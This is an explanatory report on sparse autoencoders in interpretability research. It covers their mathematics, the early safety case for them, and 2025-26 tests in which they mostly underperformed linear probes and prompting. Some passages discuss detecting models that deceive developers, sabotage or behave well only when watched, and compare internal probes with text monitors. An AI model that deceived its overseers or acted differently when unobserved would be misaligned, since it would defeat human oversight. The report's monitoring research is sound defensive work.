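# How the justification for interpretability research changed after the sparse autoencoder setbacks

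## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it meant to make possible?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the parameters that produce a network's behaviour, and in almost all cases nobody knows what mechanisms result. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify these mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, measures success by whether people understand the mechanisms behind a network's decisions well enough to predict what it will do or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

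Interpretability appeals to AI safety researchers because examining a model's internals might show whether it is harmless or behaves well only while someone is watching. The two kinds of model may produce the same outputs. In 2023 and 2024, much of this hope rested on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2025, SAEs performed worse than simpler methods on several practical tests, and laboratories and funders began to describe the purpose of interpretability differently.

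### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A list of *n* activations is a point (or an arrow from the origin) in *n*-dimensional space. A neuron is roughly one position in such a list.

Researchers can record every neuron in a network, silence it or stimulate it, and feed the network any input they like. But single neurons have no consistent relation to what the network does, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains for a general audience. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse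 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard name for this, polysemanticity, and treats it as one of the main obstacles to explaining networks in terms people can understand.

Directions may be a better unit of analysis than neurons. A feature is a concept that researchers think the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. On this view, when a text is both French and legal, the network adds a vector for "French" to a vector for "legal text", and the length of each vector shows how strongly that concept applies. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It has a weak form (some concepts are represented this way) and a strong form (all of them are). Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong form is false for some models.

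Superposition is a further hypothesis, that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but when *n* is in the thousands, it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present on any one token. That seems to be true of language, since most text is about neither DNA nor the Golden Gate Bridge. A network that packs its concepts in this way will have polysemantic neurons, because each neuron contributes to many directions.

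### Linear probes and steering

Two simpler techniques also work with directions, and researchers later compared SAEs against them. One is the linear probe, a classifier for a single property. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, labels them, and fits a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·x + b* is high for activations *x* from texts with the property and low for the rest. Probes train quickly and take little compute, but they require labelled examples, and somebody has to think of the property first.

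Steering changes a model's behaviour, whereas a probe only reads it. While the model is running, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction *v* to the activations, so that *x* becomes *x + αv*, and the remaining layers run on the result. A positive *α* should produce more of the concept in the output and a negative *α* less. The direction may be the average difference between two sets of activations, the weight vector of a probe, or an entry from the dictionary of an SAE.

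### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE without naming any concepts in advance. They run the model on a large amount of ordinary text, store the activations from one layer, and train a second, much simpler network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Most later work copied the set-up in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic. Papers of that period usually call the dictionary entries "features", but researchers later disputed whether the entries match the model's own features, so this report uses the more neutral word "latent".

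The SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how strongly each latent applies:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row for each latent. Multiplying a row by the activation $x$ gives one number, the bias $b_{enc}$ shifts it up or down, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The result $f$ is a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then builds a copy of the activation:

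$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and these columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths in $f$ multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter explanations but poorer copies. The columns of $W_{dec}$ must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

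In a toy example, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three latents, with dictionary directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of $W_{enc}$ are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), the encoder biases are 0, 0 and −2.2, and the decoder bias is zero. For an activation *x* = (3, 4), multiplying by $W_{enc}$ gives −1, −2 and 7. Adding the biases gives −1, −2 and 4.8, and ReLU leaves *f* = (0, 0, 4.8). The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04, and with λ = 0.4 the sparsity penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, for a total loss of 1.96. An activation of (2, 0) activates only the first latent, and (0, 2) only the second. The three dictionary directions therefore share two neurons, which is a small example of superposition.

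The copy is slightly too short because the penalty grows with strength. A strength of 5 would have copied the activation perfectly, but the penalty would then have been 2.00 and the loss higher. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls this effect shrinkage. To remove it, the paper changes the architecture so that the autoencoder determines which latents are active separately from how active they are.

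### Why a good copy proves little

The toy case has a second solution, 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which reconstructs the activation (3, 4) exactly. Its strengths add up to 7, so the penalty is 2.8, high enough that training will select the solution that uses only the diagonal latent. Suppose (1, 0) means "red", (0, 1) means "car", and the diagonal means "red car". The SAE uses the single "red car" latent whether the network represents a red car by adding red to car or has a separate unit for red cars. The reconstruction error is 0.04 in both cases, under 0.2 per cent of the activation's squared length, so it can't be used to tell which of the two networks produced the activation.

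Bricken and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. One of their dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. They considered whether the network represents the word and the subject separately and the sparsity penalty had combined them into single latents. On balance they thought the network does use some combined units, since these allow more precise predictions of the next word, but they could not confirm this from their data.

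The obvious way to reduce reconstruction error is to make the dictionary larger and sparser. Sharkey and colleagues point to the limit of this approach, a dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data set. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table that reconstructs every activation perfectly with a single active latent. At that limit, the training objective no longer makes sense as a measure of understanding.

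Latents might describe only the text a network was reading, rather than the network itself. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their model, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and training an SAE on the activations of the scrambled version. It still produced many latents that responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. So training does add structure to activations that the text alone does not supply, but some latents that look interpretable appear even when the network is untrained.

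Intervening on the model gives better evidence, because an SAE is trained only on activations from one point in the model and learns nothing about what later layers do with them. If switching a latent off or on changes the output in the way you would expect from its label, the direction plays some part in the computation. But this tests only one latent at a time, and it doesn't show that the network uses that latent as a unit of computation, because adding the "red car" arrow would change the output sensibly in both of the networks above.

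### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of those latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and forcing it to a high value made the model produce Arabic. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining individual neurons would not have revealed an Arabic detector.

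To see how much of the layer the 4,096 latents covered, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the SAE's copies. The copies preserved 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and those from the largest dictionary preserved 94.5 per cent. They urged readers to treat these figures with considerable caution, partly because they expected each further percentage point to need more latents than the one before.

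In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that SAEs could work on a model that people actually used, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and were trained on activations from the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The latents were often abstract. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

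They also tested how changing a latent's value affected the model's output. When they held the bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding the code-error latent high made the model output a made-up error message for correct code. Holding it strongly negative made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. This was an impressive result for a method that had worked on a toy model a few months earlier, and it explains much of that year's confidence in the method.

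### The case in 2023 and 2024

In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the long-term goals of Anthropic's research, Olah (2023) described what would come within reach if the team could resolve superposition, the main focus of its foundational work at the time. Bricken and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why this mattered. The space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with the model's size. Even if each of 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵¹² combinations, more than anyone could ever inspect. They saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate such a space" unless it could be broken into independent components. If it can, researchers could describe a few thousand components instead of every combination.

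The most ambitious safety argument of the time was called enumerative safety. Researchers would break a model into its features, list them all, and have people or other models check the list for anything dangerous, such as a feature for deceiving the user or for acting differently when no one is checking. If the list was complete and contained nothing of the kind, the model would lack the internal parts it needed for that behaviour. This would be closer to a proof that the model would not behave dangerously, even in situations no tester had thought to try, whereas ordinary testing can show only that it has not misbehaved so far.

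For this to work, the list has to be complete, every label on it has to be right, and danger has to show up in single entries. The Claude 3 Sonnet results are less encouraging on these points than the Golden Gate Bridge example. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that the model could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. About 65 per cent of that dictionary's latents were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left some 12 million in use. They also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary of about a billion live latents before it gets its own entry, and dangerous concepts may well be rare. They noted that the model can also represent a concept that has no entry by combining others, as when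 it expresses New York City through "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". By the same reasoning, a harmful plan could be a combination of entries that each look innocent.

Anthropic nonetheless had a reason to bet on scaling SAEs. Bricken and colleagues argued that much of the research programme now depended on solving a hard engineering problem, the kind that leading AI companies are good at. They estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on a single layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also focused on the tool itself. Its first progress update gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The team assumed that uses would follow once the tool was good enough, and few people in the field would have found that odd in the spring of 2024.

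### Five claims in one

The texts of these two years mix several promises that can succeed or fail separately, including complete understanding, discovering unexpected problems, detecting known problems, steering, and basic science.

*Complete understanding*, also called complete reverse engineering or ambitious interpretability, is the claim that researchers can explain all, or nearly all, of a network's computation in human terms. Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presents the new units as "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". For the claim to hold, networks must consist of parts that people can understand, a method must find nearly all of them, the part it misses must not matter, and researchers must be able to explain how the parts interact. An SAE describes the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, but leaves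 the mechanism itself, which is in the weights, to later work. Somebody must then assemble millions of small explanations into an account of the whole network, a problem that Bricken and colleagues said would remain even if SAEs solved superposition entirely. The claim needs some method of decomposition, and in 2024 SAEs were the leading candidate by a wide margin. Their failure would therefore badly weaken the claim, but would not refute it, since a better method might be found. Enumerative safety applies this claim to safety and depends on all the same conditions.

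*Discovery* means finding problems that nobody was looking for, and it is where SAEs had their clearest advantage over probes. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers start from the network's components and work out what they do, from concept-based methods, in which researchers start from a human concept and look for matching components. Only reverse engineering can find a concept that nobody thought to look for. In the standard example, a harmless one from 2023, the one-layer model had three latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third made no sense until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that decode into readable text. For discovery to work as a safety tool, an unexpected problem must have its own latent, the SAE's training text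 must contain the problem often enough for that latent to form, and a person or an automated labeller must recognise the latent among millions of others. A search that found only half of the hidden problems would still be useful. The case for discovery depends heavily on SAEs, or at least on some method that works without labels.

*Detection* means noticing when a known problem occurs. A company might want to know whether a model is currently helping with a weapon or lying to its user. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring for a specific feature among the things a good decomposition would allow. Detection needs an internal signal that is present when the problem is present, absent when it is absent, and still reliable on inputs unlike those used to build the detector. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues could show specificity, meaning that when their chosen latents were strongly active,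 the concept was there, at least as judged by another Claude model that graded about a thousand examples for each latent. They had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, or how reliably a latent becomes active when the concept is there, and left this to future work. Sensitivity matters because even a detector with no false alarms is of little use if it misses half the real cases.

This claim hardly depends on SAEs, because a linear probe does the same job when labelled examples are available. Supporters of SAEs could reasonably hope for an advantage where labels are scarce, as they are for a model that seriously deceives its developers, or where the data shift and a probe has learned to rely on an accidental pattern in its training set. The tests of 2025 examined whether SAEs have this advantage.

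*Steering* requires that a change to the activations alter the intended behaviour predictably and leave the rest of the model intact. The Golden Gate experiments produced strong, recognisable effects, but the control was not precise, since the model also claimed to be a bridge. Steering is older than SAEs, and Templeton and colleagues presented their experiments as an extension of earlier work with other methods. SAEs add a large stock of labelled directions to choose from, though the benefit of this was uncertain at the time. The team at Google DeepMind used SAEs to decompose steering vectors that other researchers had made without them, and found the components highly interpretable. When the team built its own vectors from SAE latents, the results were better in some cases, but in others it struggled to match the originals.

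*Basic science* is the justification that requires the least of SAEs and offers the least. It claims that studying networks from the inside produces reliable knowledge about how they represent and compute things, and that this knowledge will be useful in ways nobody can yet specify. For this to hold, findings must replicate and must be about networks in general more than about the tool used to study them. The early evidence was decent. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for the closest match to each latent. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, reproduced the core results on another small model. But much of the best-known basic science used no SAEs. One example in the review by Sharkey and colleagues is a small network that had learned to do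 modular addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy that the researchers who took it apart understood only in retrospect. Basic science would continue without SAEs, but the papers of 2023 and 2024 don't establish whether it will help with safety soon enough to matter.

The five claims therefore depend on SAEs to very different degrees. Discovery and complete understanding needed SAEs or something very like them. SAEs were necessary for detection and steering only if they worked better than simpler methods, and in 2024 nobody had shown that they did.

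### Doubts before 2025

Researchers had reservations about SAEs before the tests arrived, and many of these came from the people who built them. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to tell whether a dictionary was good. Templeton and colleagues called their training loss "only a proxy" for what they cared about. Their latents for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content drew attention, but they warned against reading much into the existence of such latents, because a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. The Google DeepMind team complained in its progress update that language models offer no ground truth against which to check an SAE. The team had tried simpler models where the truth is known, but found one kind hard to construct and another too simple to be informative.

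By the end of 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had built an SAE that needed about half as many active latents for a copy of the same quality. Despite this improvement on the usual measure, human raters in a blind comparison found its latents only slightly more interpretable than the old ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the same paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that an SAE can score well on the usual measures and still be useless for interpretability, and that the field had no agreed way to assess usefulness.

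For larger models the losses were severe. A January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2024) in which a dictionary of 16 million latents replaced part of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that the errors SAEs make are partly predictable from the activation itself, so they are not just noise. Kissane and colleagues (2024) looked for a latent for refusing harmful requests, a behaviour that matters for safety. They found a good one in SAEs trained on chat conversations, but mostly not in SAEs trained on general text. The latents found in a network therefore depend on the text used to train the SAE, which the review calls undesirable. People had hoped that SAEs would find the fundamental units of a network's computation.

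## What did the tests of sparse autoencoders find?

Until 2025, researchers mostly judged an SAE by how well it copied activations and how sensible its latents looked. Neither measure shows whether an SAE is useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore looked for a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might beat a well-built baseline (a simpler method used for comparison). It published the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Several other groups ran their own comparisons at about the same time. SAEs lost most of them, though by very different margins.

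### Detecting harmful intent

The Google DeepMind team trained detectors for prompts that ask for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The 4,046 training examples combined a public set of harmful requests with a public set of ordinary ones. Another 3,850 examples, from different collections, were used to test the detectors out of distribution, meaning on data that differ in kind from the training data. The team also altered some prompts to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, using different alterations for training and for the out-of-distribution test.

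Researchers did not expect an SAE to beat a linear probe on familiar data. An SAE seemed more likely to help on unfamiliar data, because a probe that can use every number in the activation may have learned accidental patterns in the training prompts. Smith and colleagues predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would avoid learning these patterns, because each latent would stand for a real concept.

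They scored the detectors by area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent scored lower, although the best came close in some cases. SAE probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on the training and validation data but did worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of the prediction.

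The team suspected at first that its SAEs were at an unfair disadvantage because it had trained them on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's actual conversations. Further training on conversations improved the results, but a gap remained.

Another experiment suggests part of the reason. The team trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The second probe scored only 0.0018 lower than the first on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution data, a gap more than 25 times as large. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly when the data changed, so a test on familiar data would hardly have revealed the loss.

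The result has two limitations. The linear probe scored 0.999, so the test left almost no room for an SAE to do better. The team had also used SAEs to find and remove accidental differences in its data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader test on 113 datasets. Each dataset contains texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement follows logically from another. To build an SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers applied directly to the activations, including an ordinary linear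 probe.

They wanted to know whether adding SAEs to the existing baselines would improve results. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Selecting on validation data avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

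With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, and also tested conditions in which a good linear probe is hard to train. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as 5 per cent, or flipped up to half of the training labels at random. For the flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe, because wrong labels make validation data unreliable for choosing between probes. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty. Smith and colleagues interpreted the same results slightly more favourably. They thought SAEs had an advantage when the labels were badly corrupted, and possibly when there were very few examples.

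Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight datasets whose prompts changed between training and testing. Here too the linear probe usually did better. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room", which one SAE latent did with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded in several languages, but evidently not every latent with a convincing label does.

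They then tried to improve the SAE probes on three of these tasks by having a language model rank the latents by relevance, based on their descriptions, so that they could drop those that looked accidental. This helped on some tasks, but the gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of data, so accidental patterns were not the main reason the SAE probes failed. The "living room" case suggests another reason, which is that even a relevant latent can fail on new prompts, but the researchers showed this on only that task.

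### Anthropic's biology-misuse classifier

These results seemed to conflict with an earlier one from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported that SAE-based classifiers were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues looked only at the last token.

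When Kantamneni and colleagues copied Anthropic's approach on a random subset of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the comparisons, up from 2.2 per cent. Anthropic's baseline took the maximum of each entry in the activation list separately, which is a poor summary if single entries have no consistent meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues then replaced that baseline with a better one, a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

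The researchers did not have Anthropic's dataset, so they could not check whether the better baseline would have matched the SAE on the original task. I would guess from the other datasets that it would have, but this is weaker evidence than a direct replication.

Kantamneni and Engels wrote in a post about the paper that they saw the same pattern throughout their project. Early results favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline. They said this was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win.

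Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024. The later ones reconstruct activations more accurately, but the performance of probes trained on them showed only a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant.

### Steering with AxBench

SAEs fell furthest behind other methods in steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers per model. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, so each concept supposedly had its own latent. For methods that need labelled data, a language model generated 144 training examples per concept.

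In the steering test, the researchers pushed the model towards a concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), which is zero if any grade is zero. A model that answers every question by talking about a bridge will therefore score badly, even if the steering effect is strong.

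The averages over the four sites were as follows.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
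| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Simply asking the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as the SAE. But nearly every method that adds a direction to the activations did poorly, and the SAE did better than the linear probe. The exception, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both tasks and scored 0.543 on steering. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples of each concept in advance.

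The detection scores suggest that bad labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance at detecting concepts. When the researchers chose the latent using labelled examples instead of its published label, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often had a latent that could detect the concept, but the published labels pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words rather than abstract ideas, and that this is partly responsible for the poor results. Still, 0.917 is barely above the 0.914 scored by a classifier that uses word counts instead of the model's activations. The latents that were better at detection were also no better at steering the model.

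### Steering with better-chosen latents

Two papers from 2026 show that SAEs steer better when researchers choose the latents differently. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench. They labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the topic tags that users had put on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs of latents and tags and chose a steering strength for each pair. On several of the sites, the average steering score was about the same as AxBench's result for LoRA, though prompting was still better.

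This is a real improvement, but the two tests measure different things. AxBench starts with a list of concepts and measures how well each method can produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen start with the latents that best match a tag, which tends to leave out concepts that the SAE represents badly. Their result shows that good steering latents exist and can be found with the right labels, but not that an SAE will have one for the concept you need. They concede that prompting is hard to beat, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. They call steering with latents "an exercise in controlled damage" that is less useful in a product than in research.

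Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how interpretable each SAE's latents were and how well it steered the model. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the one with more interpretable latents also steers better roughly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

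Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's predictions for the next token. This raised steering scores by 52.52 per cent over the best earlier selection method, but among the selected latents, steering scores had almost no correlation with interpretability. Researchers had originally hoped that people could read the labels to pick the right latents to adjust, but this improvement came from a method that mostly didn't use the labels.

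### Unlearning and deception

Unlearning methods are meant to remove specific knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used SAE latents to try to make two small Gemma models forget the answers to questions from a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge. Setting a single biology-related latent to negative values could remove some of the answers with little damage in other subjects, but setting it to zero did not work. When the researchers used several latents to remove more topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before SAEs could compete.

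A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), defends SAEs on this task and proposes holding a latent at a fixed value only under certain conditions. Smith and colleagues also mention promising results for unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images.

There is less evidence on deception. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared SAE probes with linear probes as detectors of deception. Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better but give no figures.

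Researchers have continued to work on deception probes, mostly with methods other than sparse autoencoders. Often the open question is whether a probe adds anything to a monitor that only reads the model's text. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with probes, describes the direct comparisons so far as mixed. In some studies probes matched or beat text-based monitors, for example at catching models that answer unsafe requests with deliberate falsehoods. In another, an automated auditor did no better with methods that use a model's internals. Different kinds of deception may also correspond to different directions in a model's activations, in which case one linear probe will not catch them all.

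### Do SAEs find the right features?

An SAE might lose to a linear probe and still accurately describe what the network represents. There is no ground truth for checking this in a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. Matching these settings to the data gave the SAEs an advantage, since researchers who study a real model know neither number.

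In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, which would normally look respectable, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were common ones, which is a bad sign for enumerative safety.

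In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the problem was solvable. Another design, BatchTopK, found just 3 of the 3,200 features, though it still accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance. This shows much more clearly than the "red car" example that a sparse autoencoder can copy its input well without finding the underlying features. However, the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

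### Comparison with random baselines

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could not learn properly. The first had random dictionary directions that were fixed during training, and the second had a random encoder that was also fixed. In the third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

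If the usual benchmarks measure whether an SAE has found real concepts, the ordinary SAEs should have won easily. For Gemma 2 2B, the paper's headline figures are these:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

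The interpretability score is the accuracy with which a language model, given a description of a latent, can predict which texts activate it.

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in saying that the baselines match trained SAEs, because the baseline scores do not all come from the same restricted SAE. With BatchTopK, for instance, the version with fixed directions scored 0.69 on detection but only 0.55 on changing facts. The version that scored 0.73 on changing facts had directions that could move, and it was less random than it sounds. It had plenty of room to learn, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

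An appendix to the paper also reports significance tests over three training runs for each SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on changing facts.

Training therefore does help, but less than one would expect if it were uncovering the network's own concepts. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything real. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the benchmarks and don't claim to judge SAEs in general.

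### Known defects

Researchers have identified several specific faults that probably contribute to these results:

- **Feature absorption.** A general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for words that begin with S might not respond to "snake" if there is a separate snake latent, so its label is right in most places and wrong in ones that are hard to predict.
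- **Missing features.** A dictionary leaves out concepts that the model has. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so no single dictionary can be treated as the complete list.
- **False negatives.** A latent may fail to respond when its concept is present, as the "living room" latent did in French. Smith and colleagues list this poor sensitivity among their reasons for pessimism.
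- **Unexplained error.** The part of an activation that the SAE fails to copy can contain information that a task needs. The loss of 0.048 in the harmful-intent test is an example.

Some of these faults may be fixable. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a design from late 2024 that seemed to substantially reduce both absorption and the merging of separate concepts into one latent. But Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement from any of the eight architectures they compared, which included Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features in the realistic synthetic test.

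### Where SAEs helped

SAEs were most useful for finding faults in datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the top latents responded to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data, and doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

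Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A latent that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They also examined CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent's predictions often conflicted with the labels, and in many of those cases the labels were wrong. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, the majority judgement differed from the official label for a quarter of them.

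Linear probes, a simpler method, reproduced both findings. The researchers ran one over a large body of text, looked at where it responded most strongly, and found the same punctuation problem. A linear probe also identified the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. The single latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe on those sentences, but the two were about equally accurate on the whole set.

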